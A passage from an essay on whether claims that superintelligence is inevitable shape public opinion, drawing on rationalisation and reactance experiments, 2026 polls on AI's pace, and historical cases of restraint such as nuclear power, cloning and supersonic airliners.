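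Leach goes too far in saying that neither man would consider regulation to slow AI down, at least in Altman's case, since OpenAI's founders suggested an agreed limit on yearly progress in the same year. The paper is more persuasive when it points out that witnesses called AI unstoppable but also warned that strict rules would stall it. These claims are consistent only if rules would hold back American companies while foreign developers carried on, so the witnesses needed an argument about foreign competition as well as one about technology.

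### Experiments on outcomes people expect

Psychologists have tested whether people like an outcome more when it looks more likely. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports a survey of 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University in the week before the US presidential election of November 2000. Each person read an invented forecast from experts who had supposedly predicted the last four elections to within 1%. The five versions ranged from a 51% to 43% win for Al Gore, through a tie, to a win for George W. Bush by the same margin. Everyone then rated on a nine-point scale how desirable each man's presidency would be for them.

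Supporters of both parties adjusted their ratings to the forecast. Republicans minded a Gore presidency less when it looked likely, and Democrats wanted one less when it looked unlikely. Ratings of Bush followed the same pattern, although the change among Democrats was not quite statistically significant. People who supported neither party didn't adjust their ratings, perhaps because they cared less who won.

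The forecast affected people's ratings of the candidates much less than their party loyalty did. Partial eta squared, a standard measure of effect size, runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of variation that a factor explains. Based on the paper's test statistics, it was about 0.04 for the forecast's effect on ratings of Bush and 0.06 for its effect on ratings of Gore, compared with about 0.4 for party in both cases. A forecast could make a Republican somewhat less unhappy about Gore, but not nearly enough to want him as president.

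In the second experiment, researchers told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees over the next three years. The change was either an increase or a decrease, and either very large or very small. Students objected less to a very large increase when it was more likely, and were less keen on a very large decrease when it was less likely. The odds didn't affect how they rated very small changes. The effect was again modest (about 0.06, compared with 0.6 for whether fees would rise or fall).

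No participant in either experiment was told that an outcome was inevitable. The highest chance given for a fee change was 80%. But the results suggest that calling an outcome inevitable could make people who dislike it somewhat more approving of it, and that this effect may be strongest among those who care most about the outcome.

Kristin Laurin, another psychologist, studied how people respond when an expected change takes effect. The abstract of *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports three field studies, which the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes in more detail. San Franciscans viewed a ban on selling plastic water bottles more favourably if they were surveyed on the Tuesday after it began rather than the Tuesday before. Shortly before Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers there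 reported how much of their smoking they did in various places. Asked again after the ban began, they gave lower figures for the places it covered, as if to tell themselves that they hadn't lost much. Smokers whose second survey came just before the ban didn't revise their figures.

Laurin registered the design and analysis of the third study in advance. It surveyed Americans twice before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 and once in the three days after. Attitudes to his presidency improved once he was in office, even among people who had preferred another candidate or thought he performed badly at the ceremony. The more real the presidency felt to people, the more their attitudes improved.

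Laurin concludes that polls taken before a policy starts will overestimate how much people oppose it afterwards. That probably depends on the policy. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* decision, while the court's ruling on same-sex marriage changed attitudes less. If public acceptance of superintelligence similarly rose after it arrived, that would be poor evidence that people had wanted it. A city can also repeal a ban on water bottles if people turn out to hate it, but people might not be able to reverse a decision to build superintelligence.

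### When people push back

People sometimes react in the opposite way and want a freedom more because somebody is taking it from them, which psychologists call reactance. In a 1966 experiment, participants rated a record as more desirable after learning that they couldn't choose it as a gift. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, suspected that people adjust to a restriction or resist it depending on whether it is certain.

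In one experiment, 76 students read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the change would definitely take effect. A third read that the lower limits would take effect if a majority of officials voted for them, which was likely. Compared with the first group, students told the change was certain viewed it more favourably (standardised effect 0.26), and students told it was merely likely viewed it less favourably (−0.18, narrowly missing statistical significance). The effects were much larger among students who drove a lot (0.41 and −0.40), while students who seldom drove hardly reacted.

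The students may simply have taken a settled decision as a sign that the policy was sensible. A second experiment tested this by telling 258 American adults about a ban on using a phone while driving, in either the United States or India. If people were only judging whether the policy was wise, the country shouldn't have mattered much. But only those who read about an American ban changed their views. They said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them when the ban was certain, and more when there was any chance it would fail, even a "quite small" one.

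This is hard to reconcile with the tuition experiment, in which an 80% chance of higher fees softened opposition. According to the later theory, a rise that might not happen should have made students angrier. The results may differ because a phone ban stops people from doing something they already do, while higher fees only cost them money, but nobody has shown this. It is also unclear whether superintelligence is more like the phone ban or the fee rise.

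If acceptance depends on certainty, small differences in wording could have large effects. A leader would encourage acceptance by saying that superintelligence will definitely come, but provoke resistance by saying that it will almost certainly come. News that people had stopped a similar technology could also turn acceptance into resistance. Laurin and colleagues speculate that something like this happened in the Middle East around 2011, when people who had put up with seemingly permanent governments became angry with them after seeing similar governments fall.

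All of these experiments have limitations. The groups were small, with about 17 students for each version of the tuition message and 25 for each version of the speed-limit one. The papers aren't independent checks on each other, because Kay co-wrote those of 2002 and 2012 and Laurin wrote or co-wrote those of 2012 and 2018. Participants also heard the forecasts from people they had reason to believe, such as election experts with an excellent record or their own university's trustees. AI companies don't have that advantage. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. People who don't believe that superintelligence is inevitable have no reason to adjust to it.

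### Tests on AI itself

No published experiment appears to compare the reactions of people told that superintelligence, or AI in general, is inevitable with those of people told that it is a matter of choice. Such an experiment would be inexpensive. Several studies come close, but each also varies something other than the claim of inevitability.

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) described AI to some members of a nationally representative American sample as social progress and to others as a Pandora's box. People who read about social progress were more supportive of AI. The phrase "Pandora's box" suggests that AI is both irreversible and harmful, because in the myth evils escape from the box and nobody can put them back. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two ideas.

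UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a survey experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that put the arrival of "transformative AI" anywhere from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made respondents slightly more worried but didn't significantly change their views on government safety nets. Hearing that a technology is coming soon apparently does little by itself to make people demand protection from it.

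Jeffrey (2021), in *Automation and the future of work*, ran a survey experiment with 2,500 UK residents that made some of them feel more vulnerable to losing work to machines. Their support for redistributing income stayed the same or fell. It rose when they also read an argument that the resulting inequality was unfair, especially among the more educated. Calling inequality unfair implies that somebody could have arranged things differently, which an inevitability claim denies. That may explain why support rose, but Jeffrey didn't test this explanation, and supporting redistribution is different from supporting a slowdown in AI.

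The FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, has tested a message that is almost the reverse of an inevitability claim. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) found that many people picture AI as working independently and miss the human decisions behind it. It recommends explaining that people choose the data, design and test the systems, interpret the results and decide what AI is for. The *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three online experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Some participants read a short message for at least 30 seconds and others read nothing. Those who read about human involvement were less likely to think that AI doesn't need humans to function.

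The evidence that people felt more able to control AI comes from interviews and from six focus groups with 36 people in total. After participants heard that AI finds patterns in data and has no awareness, some stopped talking about it as an outside force taking over society and began to discuss how people could direct it. In a later guide for campaigners, the FrameWorks Institute (2026) says that separating AI from human thinking "reduces fatalism and fear".

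Hearing that AI is only a pattern-finding process may make people feel more in control because there seems to be less to worry about, which may not help those who want to slow superintelligence. Most of the work also predates systems that can run research largely on their own, and the claim that people are involved at every step is less true of those systems.

### Approval and resignation

People can stop opposing a technology because they have come to think it good, which is approval. They can also go on thinking it bad but stop trying to prevent it, which is resignation. The difference is easier to see in a rough rule for when somebody has reason to act:

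chance that acting works × harm if nobody prevents the outcome > cost of acting

A person may stop opposing a technology because they expect less harm from it, which is approval, or because they expect the same harm but think acting is less likely to prevent it, which is resignation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person would pay $50,000 to avoid superintelligence and values an evening at $50. If they think an evening at a public meeting has a 1 in 500 chance of preventing it, going is worth $100 to them, so they go. If a company leader convinces them that the chance is only 1 in 5,000, going is worth $10 and they stay home, although their opinion of superintelligence hasn't changed.

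The psychologists mostly measured how desirable an outcome seemed, or how much people minded it. The results above don't show whether the Stanford students would have signed a petition against higher fees. Calling something inevitable could therefore discourage people from acting against it without making them approve of it, and the experiments wouldn't detect that effect.

Reactance, or resentment at being told that one has no choice, has the opposite effect because it leads people to expect more harm. Hearing about new dangers also leads people to expect more harm. Nathan Gardels argued in Noema in September 2026 that leaders who concede danger raise public anxiety. If the same leaders also say that nobody can slow AI, listeners expect more harm and see less chance of preventing it. Some listeners would become more active and others only more anxious, depending on which claim they believed.

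### What the polls show

Four American polls from 2026 asked, in slightly different words, about the speed of AI development. The Pew Research Center published one in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). AP-NORC, a joint project of the Associated Press and a research institute, published another in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a third, by The Economist and YouGov. A memo from Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules, cites the fourth, by the polling company Ipsos.

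| Poll | Date in 2026 | View of AI development | Share who hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February | Advancing too quickly | 63% |
| Ipsos, cited by Public Citizen | March | Needs to slow down | 66% |
| Economist/YouGov, reported by Tech Newsday | May | Moving too fast | 71% |
| AP-NORC | September | Developing too fast | 64% |

Few people want AI to go faster. Pew found that 2% thought it was advancing too slowly, 19% were content with the pace and 16% were unsure. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports AP-NORC figures of 8% for "too slow" and 27% for "about right". About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, which is one of AI companies' main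 reasons for not slowing down.

Support for a ban on more powerful AI systems depends heavily on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, with a margin of error of about four points. The institute, which favours safety rules, asked respondents to choose between two policies at a time. According to its *The AI Safety Majority*, they preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. But when the only choices were a temporary ban and no rules, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no rules. A campaigner for a ban and a company opposed to one could therefore both cite the poll accurately. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summed up its own poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

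Few surveys ask about superintelligence specifically. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* describes what the institute believed was the first large public survey to do so. Two-thirds of adults thought that advanced AI developed without proper safeguards had at least a 61% chance of causing "significant harm to humanity". A Future of Life Institute analysis (2025) adds that majorities saw the benefits as good reasons to develop expert-level and superhuman AI and the risks as good reasons not to. People who knew more about AI were even more likely to see the risks as good reasons against it. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and asking about AI without proper safeguards makes it easier to agree that harm is likely.

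In a 2026 University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, 49.5% of Americans disagreed that it would be wrong to create AI whatever its potential benefits. Nearly two-thirds thought that AI in science and technology would let humanity push beyond its current limits. But the question about creating AI covered AI in general, and a person can welcome better medical research and still object to superintelligence.

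These results make it unlikely that inevitability claims have won much approval for the present pace of AI development. An August 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which Public Citizen also cites, found that 72% of voters already preferred slowing AI down. The 2026 figures are lower, but the polls' wording differed, so they don't show that opposition has fallen.

Approval hasn't grown with use either, though it might have if people simply came to like whatever becomes part of their lives. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that Americans were using AI more but viewing it less favourably, and *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports that acceptance fell between two waves of a survey. Laurin's studies covered days or weeks, during which little else changed. People have had several years to see what AI does to jobs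 and schools, so rationalisation could be real but too weak to offset bad experiences.

Gardels's argument about anxiety is harder to check against the polls. If leaders' warnings had greatly increased public alarm in 2026, one might expect more people to say AI was moving too fast in September, when some leaders were asking for a slowdown, than in February. Pew's 63% and AP-NORC's 64% are nearly the same, but the two polls offered different answer choices, and someone who already thought AI was moving too fast could become much more anxious without changing their answer. Leaders had also given such warnings before 2026. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that the worst fear at OpenAI was of causing "significant harm to the world".

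The polls are much less informative about resignation. People who say AI is moving "too fast" may sometimes doubt that anyone can slow it. Pollsters would have to ask another question to find out, such as whether respondents think their own vote or protest could change the pace. People who want to slow AI but not stop it may be compromising with something that seems bound to come, or they may want the benefits at lower risk, and they would give the same answer either way.

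People can also tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without giving up a chatbot or changing their vote. A new data centre is more concrete, because people would have to live near it. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 US citizens about new data centres in their own area. It found that 49% were opposed (31% strongly), 21% were in favour and 30% were neutral. Fewer people strongly oppose a local data centre than say AI is moving too fast, but the strong opponents have a particular building to object to and usually a local council that can refuse it.

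Voters who want to slow AI nationally have a less obvious place to complain. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few people thought either party would handle it better. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders that the government's approach was to let the companies "do whatever they want". She was complaining about a choice politicians had made, and she clearly didn't think it was right.

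## Technologies that were slowed, refused or built anyway

People who say that nobody can stop superintelligence often appeal to history. In 2019 Altman told The New York Times, "Technology happens because it is possible," consciously paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes the remark in his 2025 Guardian essay, *Human-level AI is not inevitable*, and replies that technology comes from deliberate human choices, which people have influenced before. Past cases can help decide who is right, although no past technology is much like superintelligence.

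### The argument from history

*The future of AI is already written* (2025), by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, makes the determinist argument that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water's arrival. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy.

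The best evidence for the claim that technologies are inevitable is that several people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone. Bell's filing was the fifth that day and Gray's was the thirty-ninth. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that discoveries made only once were the exceptions that needed explaining. The writer Kevin Kelly (2010) suggests that if history ran again, a very similar sequence of inventions would appear.

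Barnett and colleagues add that societies with no contact often arrive at the same technologies. When the Aztecs and the Spanish met in 1519, they had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, money and standing armies. Attempts to hold back a useful technology have also failed. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, but gave up within about five years.

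Simultaneous invention is good evidence that removing one inventor changes little. If Hall had become a lawyer, the world would still have had cheap aluminium from Héroult. But nobody was trying to stop either man, so such cases are much weaker evidence about what happens when a society tries to prevent an invention. A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out technologies that nobody invented and those that people could have developed but left alone for years. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but no one made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses at the time.

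Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, notes that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. Some historians blame the lack of suitable animals, but Drago answers that people can push a wheelbarrow. He also notes that the determinist claim narrows during Mechanize's essay, from all technologies to those that offer quick, overwhelming advantages. If any technology that people decline to build is then judged not advantageous enough, no case could count against the claim. This objection is fair, though one can avoid the problem by judging how tempting a technology looked before people knew what would happen to it.

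In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) offers a more careful version of the inevitability claim, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide. Funding can speed up one capability and delay another. But Bostrom reasons that as general knowledge and instruments improve, even a neglected route to a capability can become so easy that a tiny effort succeeds.

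Bostrom says the conjecture could be false if a capability is too difficult however long people try, or if people never develop it. Even if the conjecture is true, the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws around them, and people may obtain a capability without using it. The conjecture also sets no date. Superintelligence in the year 2500 would satisfy it, so no period of restraint could refute it, and it gives a company no reason to build superintelligence this decade. It supports only the claim that somebody will build superintelligence some day, not stronger claims of inevitability.

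Other writers doubt that the order of inventions is fixed. *Are technologies inevitable* argues that a technology often gets an early lead by luck and then keeps it because success attracts more success, though it concedes that this matters less if few possible technologies are useful. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) accepts that physical limits will constrain future AI but argues that determinists understate how much institutions and interests steer technology.

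Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes a "surprising array" of promising technologies that people delayed or abandoned, even though many at the time thought them inevitable. Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper study. Neither his examples nor those of determinists give a success rate, because he looks for restraint and they look for failed bans, so examining a few cases in detail is more useful than counting them.

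### Supersonic airliners and nuclear power

In the 1960s the US government paid Boeing to develop an airliner that would fly at nearly three times the speed of sound. Any aircraft flying faster than sound makes a loud boom that people hear all along its path. In 1964 the government tested public reaction by flying military jets over Oklahoma City for six months, and about a quarter of residents told interviewers they could never learn to live with the booms. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967, and its campaign helped senators who already disliked the expense. In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 to stop the funding, and the Senate agreed by 51 to 46, a result that three senators could have reversed by changing sides.

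Ordinary people helped stop the American supersonic airliner, but the project was already weak. The government had spent roughly a billion dollars without getting a finished prototype. Britain and France went ahead with their own supersonic airliner, Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 and never earned back its development costs. The American project was also easy for Congress to stop because it needed public money, and legislators only had to refuse it. Frontier AI companies mostly spend private money, so legislators would have to pass a law to stop them.

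In 1973 regulators banned civil supersonic flight over American land. The ban has lasted more than fifty years, though in June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it. Its main drawback has been longer journeys for people who could have afforded supersonic fares.

Nuclear power is a better test because it worked and many countries wanted it. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, who found that local opposition tended to grow into national movements. At Bodega Bay in California, residents fought a plant planned near the San Andreas fault, and the power company gave up in 1964 after government experts doubted that the plant could survive an earthquake. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and again in 2011, a few months after the one at Fukushima. Germany decided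 in 2011 to close its reactors and shut the last three in 2023.

In the United States, safety rules did most of the work. By AI Impacts' account they made plants ten times as expensive to build. They also stopped the technology from improving, because builders usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them:

cost after n doublings of total output = starting cost × (1 − saving per doubling)ⁿ

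If each doubling of the total nuclear capacity built cut costs by 20%, a made-up figure, three doublings would roughly halve the cost (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Costs did fall in this way at first. After about 1970, companies built fewer plants and ran fewer small experiments with new designs, so they learned less and nuclear power stayed too expensive to compete in many places. High prices could then help sustain the restraint that protest had started.

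AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that resisting nuclear power has cost some countries $1–10 billion a year and caused 1,000–10,000 deaths a year, presumably in large part because they burned coal instead. Ordinary people changed the course of a valuable technology for decades and, if these estimates are right, made the world worse. Nuclear power is therefore a poor example for anyone who wants to show only that the public can slow AI, because it also shows the public slowing a technology that would have saved lives. The restraint was also local, since France went on building reactors while Italy closed its own.

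Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal, gas and dams do the same job for nearly the same price. This is a good answer, since no country that refused reactors had to go without electricity. But people can sometimes create a substitute deliberately. Drago points out that governments subsidised renewable energy before it could compete with fossil fuels, and now it can. Grace thinks that narrower AI systems, such as ones built for medicine, could deliver much of what people want from superintelligence. That would make superintelligence easier to refuse, although nobody knows how much of that benefit they can provide.

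### Genetic engineering, cloning and gene editing

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists under Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. They worried about accidentally making a dangerous microbe. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the work should restart under strict rules. The US government based its July 1976 guidelines on that agreement, requiring more secure laboratories for riskier experiments and prohibiting a few experiments altogether.

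Scientists did nearly all of this themselves. Ordinary people became involved later, most directly in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 the city council there halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months while a panel of residents studied the matter. The panel let the experiments go ahead with extra precautions.

The voluntary halt lasted about seven months. The government began to relax its guidelines at the end of 1978, when the feared accidents had not happened. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Berg's later statement that researchers had done countless experiments in the 33 years since Asilomar without causing any hazard to public health. The article treats this as proof that careful rules need not slow science, but the safety record would look the same if the danger had been small from the start. The rules did slow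 some researchers. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to Porton Down, a British military research site, to use a laboratory secure enough for its work on human insulin. A rival group working with the company Genentech used synthetic DNA, which the rules treated more leniently, and made human insulin first.

Asilomar is therefore a precedent for slowing a technology rather than refusing it. The biologists also had less to lose than AI companies do. Most depended on public grants that required them to follow the rules, and no industry yet had hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

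Human reproductive cloning comes closer to a refusal. Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Dozens of countries soon outlawed cloning a baby. The United States never passed a national ban, though several states have banned it. Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018, so cloning a human is probably feasible, but nobody has credibly reported a cloned child. Grace thinks the technology could make countries more competitive, and finds it notable that so many hold back without an explicit agreement between them.

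Restraint has been less perfect with heritable gene editing, which changes DNA that a child will pass on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Other researchers did not rush to follow him. The norm against heritable editing may not last, though, since an American start-up called Preventive raised $30 million in 2025 to research embryo editing.

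The public influenced this indirectly. Few people marched against cloning, but in polls of the early 2000s about nine in ten Americans called it morally wrong, and politicians had little to gain by defending it. Forgoing cloning has done little harm so far, because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested instead.

Barnett and colleagues say that human cloning looks like a genuine counterexample, but that it would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a meaningful advantage. They are right that the temptation is weak. If a country had cloned its best physicists in 2000, the clones would now be about the age of graduate students.

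### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the determinists' best case, because a bomb gave its owner an immediate military advantage that nothing else could replace. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) recounts that scientists saw a bomb was theoretically possible before anyone had built one, and that some tried to control or prevent it. The physicist Leo Szilárd urged colleagues to keep results from Germany. According to Grace, one method was to send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but ask the editors to delay publication. Szilárd also helped write the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb. Fear that Germany would build one first ended any thought of not building it.

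Right after the Second World War, the great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it and tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

Governments did much better at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Sweden dropped its programme in the 1960s. The women's organisation of Sweden's governing party had opposed a Swedish bomb since the 1950s, so campaigners deserve some of the credit. Swiss voters rejected a ban on nuclear weapons by about two to one in 1962, but their government never built any. American protection, the expense and the 1968 non-proliferation treaty gave governments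 reasons to abstain that had little to do with protest.

Nuclear restraint has lasted more than half a century, and it is hard to measure what countries have lost by it. Ukraine may have lost the most. It gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for security assurances, and Russia later invaded.

The record on nuclear weapons only partly supports either view. Barnett and colleagues are right that many countries built up stockpiles despite international efforts to stop them. But most countries that could have built a bomb chose not to, even though Barnett and colleagues cite the bomb as an example of an irreplaceable advantage.

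In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing its spread, because once it exists the designs and skills are available and everyone can see the benefits. That would favour stopping superintelligence before anyone builds it. Nuclear weapons are a counterexample, because no one prevented their invention during a world war in which each side feared the other's success, but treaties and alliances later did a lot to limit their spread. Heninger's reasoning is still plausible for a technology developed in peacetime and in public.

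### How AI compares

The table compares the cases with superintelligence on features that might make restraint easier or harder. The entries are rough judgements.

| Technology | Commercial value | Builders | Visibility | Military use | Clarity of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliner | Doubtful | One American company and two foreign projects | Anyone could hear it | Slight | Obvious beneath the flight path |
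| Nuclear power | High, but widely shared | Many power companies | Very high | Indirect, through fuel and skills | Rare, dramatic accidents |
| Recombinant DNA in 1975 | Uncertain, later high | Many laboratories | Low | Possible | Hypothetical |
| Human cloning and heritable editing | Small so far | Few specialised teams | Low until a birth | Slight and slow | A child whom people can picture |
| Nuclear weapons | Almost none | A few governments | High for tests, lower for factories | Decisive | Plain after Hiroshima |
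| Superintelligence | Potentially enormous | A handful of companies | High for data centres, low for what runs in them | Potentially decisive | Disputed |

AI looks most like nuclear weapons in its military use. But unlike nuclear weapons, which governments had to pay for, AI also has commercial value, so customers pay for it.

Visibility is in between. AI Impacts notes that anybody can tell early on that a company is building a nuclear plant, but a data centre training a powerful model may look much like one updating a search engine. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes tracking new AI chips and moving all large groups of them into monitored data centres. The falling costs that OpenAI's founders described would make this harder each year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the computing needed for the same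 ability has historically fallen threefold each year. If that continued, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years (100,000 ÷ 3⁵), which inspectors could easily miss. This is how, in Bostrom's conjecture, progress elsewhere makes the forbidden route easy. For that reason, both proposals would restrict some AI research as well as chips. Uranium enrichment has also become cheaper, but much more slowly.

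The harm from superintelligence is harder to foresee than the harm from a reactor. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI Impacts suspects that such incidents do a lot to sustain restraint. A comparable accident could turn people against advanced AI, provided that they survived it and could still respond. AI Impacts also points out that two nuclear plants are about twice as risky as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. Limiting superintelligence to nine reckless builders might therefore count as a complete failure, even though non-proliferation can count as a success with nine nuclear powers.

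Scientists have sometimes kept a field small by refusing to work in it. For decades climate researchers avoided geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet by methods such as spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years, according to AI Impacts. Evidently a few respected people had been holding the field back without any law. So many AI researchers have built careers on their subject that it is much too late for them to avoid it entirely, but they could still treat some experiments as unacceptable.

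### Few builders and a great deal of money

Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* argued for restraint when, by her account, people who worried about AI mostly dismissed the idea. The essay argues that slowing a technology out of caution is common, and lists nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering, genetically modified food and much of medicine as examples. From the 1970s to the 2000s, for instance, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Caution probably did harm in several of these cases, but they are still evidence for Grace's point that economic forces are weaker than people assume.

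Grace also thinks restraint doesn't need a world government. People in different countries may separately conclude that something is dangerous, or avoid it because others would shun them, as with cloning. Grace suggests that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories might be enough for a decent slowdown, but admits to having little evidence for this. The suggestion looks optimistic now that several of those leaders have described the danger at length and continued to develop AI.

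Pressure to build AI is limited, and a temporary delay can be valuable. Grace's most useful observation is that people tend to treat any such pressure as infinitely strong and any delay that isn't permanent as worthless. An extra two years is a long time for safety research or for a change of government, and when regulation or public distaste slows a technology, the delay is often much longer.

The number of builders matters too. In *On Inevitability*, Fernando Borretti (2026) asks how something inevitable can be so centralised. He counts two true frontier companies, both in one city, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance slightly and hire the same few researchers from each other, work that a lone genius with a laptop can't do. He says it would have been much easier to argue that nuclear weapons would spread everywhere when Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted them.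 He also suggests saying "10-inevitable" for something that must happen within ten years, so that nobody can shift from a claim about the far future to one about the present.

Two is too low a count, given how much computing power Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have, but the argument survives with five. Suppose that each builder has a 90% chance of obeying a limit and that they decide independently (both are invented assumptions). The chance that all of them obey is

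0.9⁵ ≈ 59% with five builders, and 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% with fifty.

Real builders don't decide independently. A law can bind them all, and one company's refusal can lead others to refuse. The argument that someone else will build it concerns this effect of one company on the others. Having few builders makes restraint feasible but doesn't make it likely. In 1945 only the United States could build an atomic bomb, and it built one, at a cost of about $2 billion.

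A serious objection to all of these arguments is that AI is far more profitable than anything people have restrained. One reader of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* commented that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later. Nuclear plants pay back much more slowly, so politicians had less to lose by regulating them.

AI Impacts once gave a partial answer by pointing out that people had passed up larger sums than were being spent on AI. It estimated that geoengineering could prevent $1–10 trillion of damage a year for $1–10 billion, and that infecting volunteers to test Covid vaccines might have saved billions or trillions of dollars by speeding up approval. Annual funding for AI was around $100 billion at the time. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta now expect to spend more than seven times that on capital projects in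 a single year, though not all of it on AI.

Who gets the money matters even more. A power company can't charge people for the cleaner air that a reactor gives them, and Pfizer would not have earned much more by selling its vaccine two months sooner. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting strong temptation. An AI company can charge its users directly, so the people who decide whether to build are also the ones tempted by the money.

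One of Borretti's two replies is that modern societies already forbid many valuable things, including nuclear plants and much ordinary house-building, and care more about harm than about benefit. Many regulators do, because, as AI Impacts explains, officials are blamed if they approve something that goes wrong and get little credit if it goes well. But they can only be cautious about AI if somebody first gives them the power to refuse it.

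His other reply is that the profits are an illusion, because people would lose control of superintelligent machines and would not share in the wealth. Grace makes a similar point, that nobody has an incentive to build a machine that ruins its owner. The profit objection would fail if builders believed this, but few do. An executive who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of a fortune may continue, particularly since most of the people the catastrophe would harm have no share in the fortune. The historical cases suggest that outsiders have to change that calculation, through law or by making the work disreputable, because builders seldom give up large profits they expect to keep.

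### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

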